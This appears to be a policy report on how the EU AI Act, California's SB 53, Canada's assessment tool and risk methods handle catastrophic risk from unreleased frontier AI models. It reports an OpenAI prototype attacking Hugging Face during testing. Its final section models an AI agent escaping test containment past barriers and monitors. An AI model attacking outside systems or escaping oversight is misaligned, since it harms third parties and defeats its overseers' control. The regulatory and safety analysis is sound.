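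Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reads these provisions together to mean that the Act begins to apply when a company first deploys a system, to customers or its own staff, unless the system exists solely for scientific research. Anything earlier is arguably outside the law. The words "own use in the Union" also do not obviously cover engineers in San Francisco, though Apollo Research suggests that the Act could still apply if the company passed the system's output to staff in the EU. Pistillo acknowledges that the whole question remains open, and the Act does not mention internal deployment by name.

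### What the Code of Practice asks for before release

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models partly fills this gap. It sets out how developers that sign it will meet their duties under the Act. Its safety chapter, as quoted by Pistillo, requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They may continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

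The Code treats a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. Signatories must also tell the authorities, in a Model Report, how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This information about internal deployment is useful, but it mostly arrives when the model is about to be released.

Pistillo warns against assuming that these early duties cover internal models in general. A developer that plans to sell a model in the EU has duties during its development, but that doesn't settle whether the developer has any for a model it will never sell. The Code would therefore have given OpenAI a reason to assess GPT-5.6 Sol before release, but it might not have covered the more capable prototype.

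Enforcement also began too late to help. On 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack, the EU's AI Office gained its powers to demand documents and evaluate frontier models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### Where California's law mentions internal use

California's SB 53 applies more clearly to dangers that arise before release. It requires large frontier developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models. The statute's definition of that risk extends to development, so it can cover models that are not for sale. Developers must also describe in their published safety frameworks how they protect their models from theft or tampering.

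The prototype would therefore be covered if its training exceeded the statute's computing threshold. But the law mainly requires the company to describe in writing what it does, and lets it decide how closely to monitor a test. A duty to manage catastrophic risk may also barely apply to a test that seems likely to cause only modest damage.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI called in August for the law to go further and require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation, and stronger security throughout development. The company had lobbied against SB 53 the year before.

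| Provision | What it applies to | Is an unreleased model covered? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, "placing on the market" | A model's first supply in the EU | Usually not, though some internal uses count as supply |
| AI Act, "putting into service" | A system's first intended use, including the provider's own use in the EU | Arguably, once it is part of a working internal system |
| AI Act, Article 2(6) | Exempts models and systems made and used solely for scientific research | No, if research really is the only purpose |
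| AI Act, Article 2(8) | Exempts research and testing before sale or service | No, for as long as that stage lasts |
| AI Act, Recital 97 | Denies systemic-risk models the exemption for internal use | Probably in everyday internal use, but not in pure research or prototyping |
| Code of Practice | Signatories' work throughout a model's life | Yes, if it is meant for the EU market; otherwise unclear |
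| SB 53 | Large frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk, including from internal use | Yes, if it is above the computing threshold |

Of the dangers described earlier, everyday internal deployment is the most likely to fall under existing rules. In Europe, testing is the least likely to, because Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts it by name. Coverage of theft is uneven, since SB 53 covers the security of unreleased models, while the AI Act's duties for models apply only where there is a link to the market.

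### The cost to research

One objection to closing these gaps is that researchers need to be free to run experiments that fail. Developers discard many experiments within days, and the work of documenting and approving each one would far outweigh the benefit. University laboratories and small companies would suffer most because they have no compliance departments.

In 2026, OpenAI said that its stronger safeguards for training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and needed a meaningful amount of computing power. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Both companies could afford this, but Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, doubts that their competitors could. A company that already has the safeguards gains an advantage when the law makes everyone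 else buy them, so OpenAI's request for tougher rules may serve both safety and its own market position.

Rules that make evaluations slow or legally risky could also reduce safety, because developers rely on evaluations to find out whether a model is dangerous and might run fewer of them. After its incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. The pause was reasonable, but while it lasted, outside specialists had fewer chances to discover what those models could do.

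These are good arguments against regulating all research, but weaker ones against regulating a few companies that run powerful agents with the safeguards turned off. Biologists accept stricter rules for work on dangerous pathogens than for work on yeast, and an AI law could similarly set containment and monitoring duties only for high-risk tests of frontier models. Freedom of science is also a poor reason to let an experiment damage an outside company that never agreed to take part. Choosing the threshold for these duties is difficult because a developer may not know that a model is high-risk until after testing it.

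### Regulating the company

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation as another way to address the problem. The main object of regulation would be the company rather than the individual model or its use. Bank supervisors similarly examine how a whole bank manages risk, without waiting for it to sell a particular loan.

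Such a law for frontier AI could cover any company that spends more than a set amount on developing AI. It might require these companies to secure model weights, control tests and track how staff use unreleased models. The same security rules would apply to models intended only for research and models intended for sale, so nobody would need to decide when a prototype became a product. A small start-up or a university department would stay below the threshold. SB 53 already partly follows this approach, because its heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue as well as the computing power used in training.

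Regulating companies that spend above a threshold also has weaknesses. A company below the threshold could still build or obtain a dangerous model, especially as the cost of a given capability falls. Someone who steals a model's weights is unlikely to comply with the rules. Even a rule that covers the right companies must specify what they have to do. Requiring only a policy document would not stop a badly run test.

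Anthropic's July incidents happened in an outside partner's test environment, so supervision limited to the developer's own premises would have missed them. Regulators would need either to cover specialist testing firms directly, although many are small, or to make the developer responsible for every organisation it gives access to an unreleased model. Anthropic has voluntarily moved towards the second arrangement by asking everyone who tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a common set of practices.

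## Do risk-tiered laws such as the EU AI Act cover catastrophic risk?

The AI Act's original tiers sort AI systems by what people use them for and largely leave out catastrophic risk. During negotiations, lawmakers added separate duties for developers of the most capable models, and those duties cover dangers such as AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

### Tiers based on use

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, when most AI products did one job, and the proposal based each product's risk tier on its intended job. The Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and, from December 2026, apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk uses include sorting CVs, scoring exams and loan applicants, and running safety components of critical infrastructure.

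Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must set up risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, and register the system in an EU database, as the European Commission explains in its answers to common questions. The provider of a limited-risk chatbot mainly has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Providers of minimal-risk systems have no duties. When the Commission was preparing the proposal, the estimate was that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements.

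This arrangement suits a CV sorter, whose maker knows who will use it and whom a mistake could hurt. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so the same model can summarise emails (minimal risk), answer customers' questions (limited risk), rank job applicants (high risk) and guess employees' moods from their voices (banned). The tier changes with the use even though the model's abilities stay the same. The tiers also apply only to AI systems, and a model on its own does not count as an AI system.

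If a developer offered the public a model that could find and exploit flaws in hospital software as an ordinary chatbot, it would belong in the limited-risk tier, because no provider would list attacks on hospitals as an intended use. That tier would require the developer to make sure users knew they were talking to an AI. Providers of high-risk systems must also consider foreseeable misuse, but that duty wouldn't apply to this chatbot because it isn't on the high-risk list.

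### How models got their own rules

This gap became hard to ignore after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to apply some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses. Its version was still organised around the tiers, and it let providers opt out of these duties through their instructions, in the clause that Kolt criticised. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted instead to place duties on the developers of foundation models, regardless of how the models were used.

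France, Germany and Italy objected that November. France and Germany both had promising model developers. The three governments argued that the Act should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology, and proposed that model developers follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties.

The compromise of December 2023 required developers of all general-purpose models to document their models, and it also placed binding safety duties on developers of the most capable ones. But it left the details to a code of practice that developers could help write.

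### Which models count

The legal definition of systemic risk, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, has three elements. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through products and services that other companies build on the model.

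Systemic risk, as the EU AI Act defines it, is not quite the same as catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk using thresholds for deaths, serious injuries and financial damage, but the EU definition contains no numbers. Because the EU definition includes harm to fundamental rights, a widely used model that discriminated against millions of people could in principle pose a systemic risk even if no one died.

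The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the current text, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is just over the Act's threshold.

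A developer chooses *N* and *D* before training, so it usually knows in advance whether a model will qualify. Article 52 (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman) requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore hear about a model before training has finished, which is more warning than most product laws give a regulator.

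Training computation is an imperfect measure of capability, because a better training method can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, taking into account how autonomously the model works and what tools it can use, and it can change the threshold as the technology improves. But designation requires evidence about capabilities, and if a developer has no duty to notify, the Commission may not have that evidence until something goes wrong. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that developers can also contest the presumption by showing that their model's capabilities pose no systemic risk despite the computation used.

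### What developers of these models must do

Article 55 imposes four duties. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use. It must report serious incidents, and it must protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attackers.

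These provisions don't specify how safe a model must be. For that, developers can turn to the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025. The chapter first requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The Commission notes that several passages concern a model's autonomy and its use in agents.

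The developer then has to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. For cyberattacks, it might work out how an attacker could use the model to break into a power company, and test the model on the steps involved. The tests have to bring out the model's full ability, because a model that fails with poor instructions may succeed with better ones.

The developer uses acceptance criteria to make a decision based on the results. It defines tiers of risk, usually by capability, and says which are acceptable and with what safeguards. One tier might cover models that help a skilled hacker work faster, and the next might cover models that carry out a whole attack on a well-defended network. The developer must leave a safety margin because tests can miss things and a model's abilities can grow after release as people connect it to new tools.

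The tier determines what mitigation is needed. The developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor what users do with it, or release it first to a small group. If the risk is still unacceptable, the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model.

This procedure is especially useful for rare disasters because it doesn't depend on a history of accidents. A developer has to act when its model reaches an unacceptable tier, even if no one has been harmed. However, the developer defines the tiers. It must justify them to the AI Office, but the Code sets no common limit, so two companies can test equally capable models and reach different decisions. Signing the Code is also optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign is still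 bound by Article 55 and has to satisfy the Commission by other means.

### One model used for hiring and tested for cyberattack

Suppose an American developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and sells access to it in the EU. A German software company builds a tool on the model to rank job applicants, and a Dutch retailer uses the tool. The developer also tests whether the model can help with cyberattacks.

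The two uses of the model create separate duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer must give the German company enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet its own legal obligations. The Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's amendment of July 2026, also requires the two companies to agree in writing on information, technical access and other help. The table shows the duties that will be in force once the rules for hiring tools apply.

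| Who | Duties arising from the hiring tool | Duties arising from the cyberattack risk |
|---|---|---|
| American developer | Inform and assist the German company | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risk, secure the weights |
| German software company | Manage risks, check data for bias, keep logs, design for human oversight, assess conformity, register the tool | Protect its own tool from attack, but no duty to test whether the model could help an attacker |
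| Dutch retailer | Follow the instructions, assign someone to oversee the tool, tell applicants about it | None |
| Supervisor | National authority | EU AI Office |

The developer's duties concerning cyberattack and the German company's high-risk duties do not depend on each other. If the developer had used only 8 × 10^24 operations, its duties concerning cyberattack would disappear unless the Commission designated the model, but the German company and the retailer would have the same duties as before. If the German company made a recipe app instead of a hiring tool, its high-risk duties would disappear, but the developer would still have to test for cyberattack.

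One regulator can oversee both the model and the tool when the same company makes them. The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole supervision of most systems that a provider builds on its own model, including hiring tools. If the American developer sold the CV ranker itself, the AI Office would oversee both the bias checks and the cyberattack tests.

If the retailer instructed a public chatbot to rank applicants instead of going to the German company, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties in the German company's row. The chatbot's original provider would have to help, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. A version of the clause that Kolt criticised therefore remains, but it now excuses the provider only from helping with the hiring tool, not from the duties in Article 55.

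### Enforcement since August 2026

The safety duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request is enough for a fine. The maximum fine for using a banned practice is higher, at 7 per cent or €35 million. An employer that illegally monitors its workers' emotions can therefore be fined a larger share of its turnover than a developer that never checks whether its model can help make a weapon.

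The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when these powers began, according to Stan's earlier report. That is a small team for checking the work of companies with thousands of technical staff. The Omnibus adds a promise of "adequate resources" for the AI Office, subject to the EU's normal budget procedure.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the questions covered how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs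 d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

In the same week, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright rules. Copyright is a present concern with organised, identifiable complainants, and many developers had published little or nothing about their training data. Other work like this can quickly fill the office's time, although the requests do not show that copyright took staff away from safety.

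If a company fails to answer, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company if it ignores that one too. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

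A recall is a strong threat against a product that earns money, but a much weaker one against a research prototype with no customers. OpenAI had already shut down the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) quotes the researcher Harshvardhan Pandit, who warns that a provider can say it has fixed the problem or moved on to another model. Pandit wants regulators to specify what safeguards they can demand, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer fixes the safety problem.

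It is also unclear how far the Commission's powers extend before a model's release. The Commission told Soares that the safety duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus on models still in testing. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the powers are sufficient and that the AI Office needs political backing and expertise to use them.

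The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents. In November, civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote an open letter urging EU leaders to go beyond questions and use evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also objected that the most demanding duties rest on what developers say about themselves, and asked that the EU be able to check claims about computation and test results (letter summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This gap is important because a developer that understates its training computation might never appear on the AI Office's list, and a small unit cannot repeat every evaluation it receives.

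### The delayed rules for high-risk uses

The Act's rules for hiring tools were also due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, along with the rules for other uses on the high-risk list, such as credit scoring. Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Systems already on the market by those dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030. A company that starts selling a CV ranker in November 2027 and leaves its design alone could therefore keep selling it to private employers without meeting the new requirements.

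In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council give two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and bodies meant to check compliance. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

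The Omnibus did not change the duties in Article 55. Those duties were easier to start on time because they depend on one central office, a few companies and a code that was already complete. The high-risk rules need detailed standards for many industries and working authorities in 27 countries. The EU therefore started enforcing its rules on systemic risk at least 16 months before its main rules on biased hiring software, although the Act began as a law about uses like hiring.

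Colorado enacted its AI Act, the closest American counterpart to the EU's, in 2024 to protect people from discrimination when AI influences important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. The Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users to complete impact assessments. Legislators first delayed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect with a narrower law that relies mainly on notices and explanations for the people concerned.

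Colorado never added rules for models. A developer could have complied with the original Act without checking whether its model could help with a cyberattack, as long as nobody used the model for one of the listed decisions.

### One law or two?

The AI Act is best understood as two laws in one text that share some institutions. The amended Article 1, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists the requirements for high-risk systems and the rules for general-purpose models as separate items, with a further item for monitoring, governance and enforcement.

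The use-based law still helped make the model rules possible. When ChatGPT appeared, the EU already had a bill under negotiation, a legal basis for it in the single market, and negotiators who had worked on AI for more than a year. A separate proposal on frontier models would have started from nothing, and three large governments that opposed it might have blocked it. Because the model rules were part of a larger bill, opponents could bargain over their content but could not easily abandon the whole Act.

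The common regulator could also become more useful over time. The Omnibus lets the AI Office enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff when it investigates a system built on the company's own model, such as a chatbot. If the company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. These powers concern systems, whereas the Office supervises models mainly through documents and technical evaluations. But an inspector who examines a chatbot may learn a good deal about its underlying model, and the law lets the Office use that information for any purpose of the Act. The main limitation is that most frontier developers train and test their models in the United States.

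Companies that build ordinary products on AI models may also notice problems. They can complain to the AI Office about a model provider's documentation or cybersecurity through a dedicated channel, and the office has separate tools for the public and for whistleblowers. For example, a software company that finds a security flaw in a model while building a hiring tool could alert the office, which supervises the model.

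The opposing case is that the tiers do nothing to control systemic risk. The hiring example supports this, since changing the model's use does not affect the developer's duty to test for cyberattack risks. The timetable also supports it, because the Commission has been enforcing Article 55 since August 2026 although the high-risk rules are not in force. California passed SB 53 without first creating use-based tiers, so a government does not need them to regulate frontier models.

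Product law may have weakened the EU AI Act's rules on models. The Act took the idea of "placing on the market" from older legislation on goods, which makes it unclear whether the rules apply to models still in testing.

The Act's high-risk requirements could still help reduce one kind of catastrophic risk, the failure of systems that many people depend on. AI that controls safety functions in an electricity grid is high-risk under the Act, and its provider will have to show that it is accurate, robust and secure and that people can oversee it. If many operators rely on the same model, those requirements could stop a single flaw from causing a widespread failure. Article 55's obligations on model developers cannot replace them, because a developer doesn't know how each grid operator has connected the model or what happens when it stops working. For systems on the high-risk list, these requirements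 won't apply until December 2027.

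## Can an impact assessment weigh a disaster that has never happened?

An impact assessment can easily describe a disaster that has never happened, but weighing that disaster against a system's benefits is harder because there are no past cases to show how often it occurs. Two official assessments, one Canadian and one European, mostly avoid this problem. Both concern decisions about individual people, and neither automatically stops a system that gets a bad result.

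### Canada's questionnaire

A senior official in each department is responsible for completing Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which covers administrative decisions such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains that departments should fill in the online questionnaire when design begins and again before launch, then publish the result.

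The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four impact levels. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, it can deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. The table shows the main duties at each level under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

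| Impact level | Risk score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or none) | 0–25% | None | Software may decide alone | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may decide alone | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must decide | Head of the department |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person must decide | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

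Suppose a system has 90 risk points, which is 53 per cent of the maximum and puts it at Level III. If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and the system drops to Level II. A person no longer has to make the final decision, and the department head no longer has to approve the system. That may be reasonable if the safeguards address the main danger, but the deduction is the same even if most of the points come from good record-keeping.

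The scoring has two features that would be serious faults in an assessment of catastrophic risk. First, a department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so ignorance makes a system look safer. Second, the questions about impact carry only 52 of the 169 points, slightly fewer than the 55 for questions about data. A system with every impact point and no others would score 31 per cent and land at Level II, so severity alone cannot bring a system before the Treasury Board.

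Even the highest score does not automatically bar a system, but at Levels III and IV the people who must approve it can refuse. A department that ignores the Directive can face sanctions under Canada's financial administration law. However, the Directive excludes systems in test environments, and it does not cover a frontier developer's own experiments because they are not administrative decisions.

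### The EU's fundamental rights assessment

The European assessment has no score. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 27*, the organisation that uses a high-risk system, called the deployer, must describe:

- how it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- how people will oversee the system;
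- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. It does not apply to AI that runs safety functions in critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid, even though such systems are high-risk.

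Deployers must finish the assessment before they first use the system, send the results to the national market surveillance authority, and update the assessment if the facts change. Article 27 does not define an unacceptable level of risk or require deployers to wait for approval. An authority that objects to the results would have to use its other powers under the Act.

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft of the form that deployers will have to use for fundamental rights impact assessments. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes a questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27, with a notice explaining who must complete it and when. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and some deployers will test the form on their own systems. The assessments become mandatory on 2 December 2027.

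Loss of life would count as harm to a fundamental right, so a deployer could mention a disaster on the form. But a bank that uses a frontier model to score loan applicants cannot tell whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, and has no reason to find out. The developer knows much more about the model, but Article 27 does not apply to developers as such. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) criticises the duty for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, even for present harms.

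### What organisations do with the forms

Canadian departments were slow to publish assessments. Almost two years after the government issued the Directive, Borthwick (2021) counted one, in *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. By 2024 there were 18, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*.

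Canada's first federal AI register, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems in 42 institutions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86 per cent of them are for internal use. Many of those probably make no decisions about the public, so the total does not mean that hundreds of assessments are missing. The register leaves out much of what a reader would need to judge the risk. Its entries describe what the technology does, but rarely how uncertain its results are or how much discretion its human users have.

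The quality of an impact assessment depends partly on who completes it. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) reports that Canadian departments often left early assessments to IT staff, and that the results improved when people with different expertise worked together. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) found that many organisations that develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically.

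Older kinds of impact assessment have similar problems. The Scottish Government's literature review *Impact assessment in governments* found that officials often start assessments late and put minimal work into them. Late assessments are especially weak because the department has already chosen a design and may have spent most of the budget.

Legal scholars have an institutional explanation for this. An impact assessment is meant to make designers think about social harm while they can still change the design, and to leave a record that outsiders can learn from. Both purposes depend on the organisation that writes it. Its lawyers may avoid putting damaging facts on paper, its managers may treat a complete form as proof of safety, and its engineers may concentrate on the harms they know how to measure. Even a flawed record can help a regulator understand the industry if companies have to share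 it. A frontier developer has the same incentives to write a weak assessment, and it also stands to lose a great deal of money if the assessment delays a release.

### How a score can hide a catastrophe

Many organisations rank risks on a five-by-five grid, rating likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two numbers. A very unlikely catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5, while a likely, moderate harm scores 4 × 3 = 12 and so gets attention first. Ranking by expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the harm, can reverse that order.

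| | Rare catastrophe | Likely moderate harm |
|---|---|---|
| Grid score | 1 × 5 = 5 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Probability | 0.1% | 50% |
| Harm if it happens | 1,000,000 deaths | 100 injuries |
| Expected loss | 1,000 deaths | 50 injuries |

Even if an injury were as bad as a death, the catastrophe would have 20 times the expected loss. The grid gets the order wrong because its numbers are only ranks. In this example, a severity of 5 is 10,000 times as bad as a severity of 3, although the score is only five-thirds as high. The scale also stops at 5, so an accident that kills 100 people may receive the same severity score as a pandemic.

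A method for EU-funded researchers, set out as non-binding advice in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), avoids part of this problem. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) explains that assessors rate the impact on each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, taking account of how many people the harm could reach and how hard it would be to repair. They do not combine the ratings into one number, so a good result for privacy cannot cancel a bad one for health. However, the top rating has no upper limit, and a team has to notice a danger before it can rate it.

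### When nobody can defend the probability

Expected loss is only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it. In the example above, the catastrophe has the greater expected loss if its probability exceeds 1 in 20,000. Suppose one expert thinks it is 1 in 1,000 and another thinks it is 1 in a million. The first expects 1,000 deaths and ranks the catastrophe first, while the second expects one death and ranks it last. Averaging their probabilities gives about 500 expected deaths, but nearly all of that comes from the first expert's estimate, so the average does little to settle the disagreement.

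Decision theorists speak of deep uncertainty when nobody can give a numerical probability. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought this was true of some long-range questions, such as the price of copper in 20 years. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, argues that the idea is no use to policymakers because they have to choose anyway. A regulator who lets a company release a model has treated the risk as acceptable, even if they refuse to put a number on it. Phillips-Robins wants agencies to estimate costs and benefits in numbers and also to justify their decisions in words, since a calculation based on a tiny probability of an enormous loss can easily mislead.

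The argument shows that every decision treats a risk as large or small, but not that anyone knows which it is. An agency could estimate the risk of every AI disaster it can think of and still be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Tokson's *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) proposes maximin, a rule that needs less precise numbers. A policymaker compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If an unregulated technology could kill millions of people and regulation would at worst delay some useful products, a policymaker following maximin should regulate. Tokson was replying to Kapoor and Narayanan, who had argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy and that governments should not restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

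Tokson also thinks that experts can estimate the risk of extinction by multiplying three chances: that someone builds an AI system more capable than people, that its goals conflict with ours, and that it then destroys us. Historical cases, such as the many species that humans have driven to extinction, offer some guidance on each. But multiplying the chances also multiplies their errors, so if each could be anything from 10 to 50 per cent, the result could be anything from 0.1 to 12.5 per cent.

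Maximin is hard to apply because strict regulation can also have a terrible worst case. Blocking a powerful model, for example, might delay a vaccine during the next pandemic. Phillips-Robins rejects the closely related precautionary principle, partly because it often gives no clear answer. Tokson limits maximin to cases where the risk of catastrophe is more than trivial, but deciding whether it is requires a judgment about probability. Kolt's proposal to give extra weight to worst-case outcomes requires a similar judgment.

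### The worst-case rule in American environmental law

US agencies have faced this problem for decades in the environmental impact statements they write under the National Environmental Policy Act. In 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that oversees these statements, adopted a rule for cases where an agency could not get information essential to its decision because the research would cost too much or nobody knew how to do it. The agency could still go ahead, but first it had to describe the worst case and indicate how likely it was.

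Courts enforced the rule. In 1983, a federal appeals court ruled that the Army Corps of Engineers could not approve an oil port at Galveston, Texas, without analysing what would happen if a supertanker lost its entire cargo in the bay. Critics objected that a project's opponents could always think of something worse, and that the rule made agencies waste time on speculation.

The Council replaced the rule in 1986. The new rule required agencies to summarise the credible scientific evidence about reasonably foreseeable harm and to evaluate that harm using generally accepted methods. It expressly included low-probability catastrophes, as long as the analysis rested on credible scientific evidence and not on "pure conjecture".

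The Supreme Court accepted the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. A lower court had ordered the Forest Service to prepare a worst-case analysis of the resort's effect on mule deer. The Supreme Court disagreed. It also held that the Act does not require an agency to choose the safest option and "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency can therefore describe a possible disaster accurately, decide that the project is worth the risk and go ahead.

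The 1986 rule no longer applies across the government, because the Council withdrew all its regulations under the Act in 2025, after an executive order from President Trump. The Act remains in force and agencies follow their own procedures, so they may now treat unlikely catastrophes differently from one another.

The 1986 wording is probably a better model for AI than the 1978 rule. It prevents an assessor from ignoring a disaster merely because it is unlikely, but it does not require the assessor to address every frightening scenario. Its weakness is that someone must already have credible evidence. For an unreleased frontier model, the developer holds most of the evidence and may not have looked for the danger.

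### Methods built for rare disasters

Engineers in hazardous industries can estimate the risk of a disaster without a history of complete disasters. In probabilistic risk assessment, they break a possible accident into steps, estimate the chance of each and combine the results. Nuclear engineers have used this method since the 1970s. They have seen few meltdowns but have plenty of data on how often pumps and valves fail.

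In an invented example, an AI agent tries to escape in 1 test in 10. The barrier around the test fails to stop 1 attempt in 100, and the monitoring system misses 1 escape in 100. If the failures are independent, an undetected escape happens in 1 test in 100,000. Over 10,000 tests, the chance of at least one undetected escape is about 10 per cent.

If a shared flaw disables both the barrier and the monitoring in 1 test in 1,000, the chance of at least one undetected escape rises to about 67 per cent. Two safeguards that fail together offer little more protection than one, which matters if a company uses the same model to do a task and to watch for misbehaviour. The method is also less reliable for AI agents than for valves because an agent may search for a way out that the calculation did not include.

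A risk threshold is the highest probability of a given harm that a regulator or company will accept. Aviation authorities, for example, expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, such as whether a model can give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that their safety frameworks generally include tests for dangerous capabilities. A company can test a capability today without knowing how many people would misuse it, but without that information it cannot tell how likely a disaster is, even if a model crosses the threshold.

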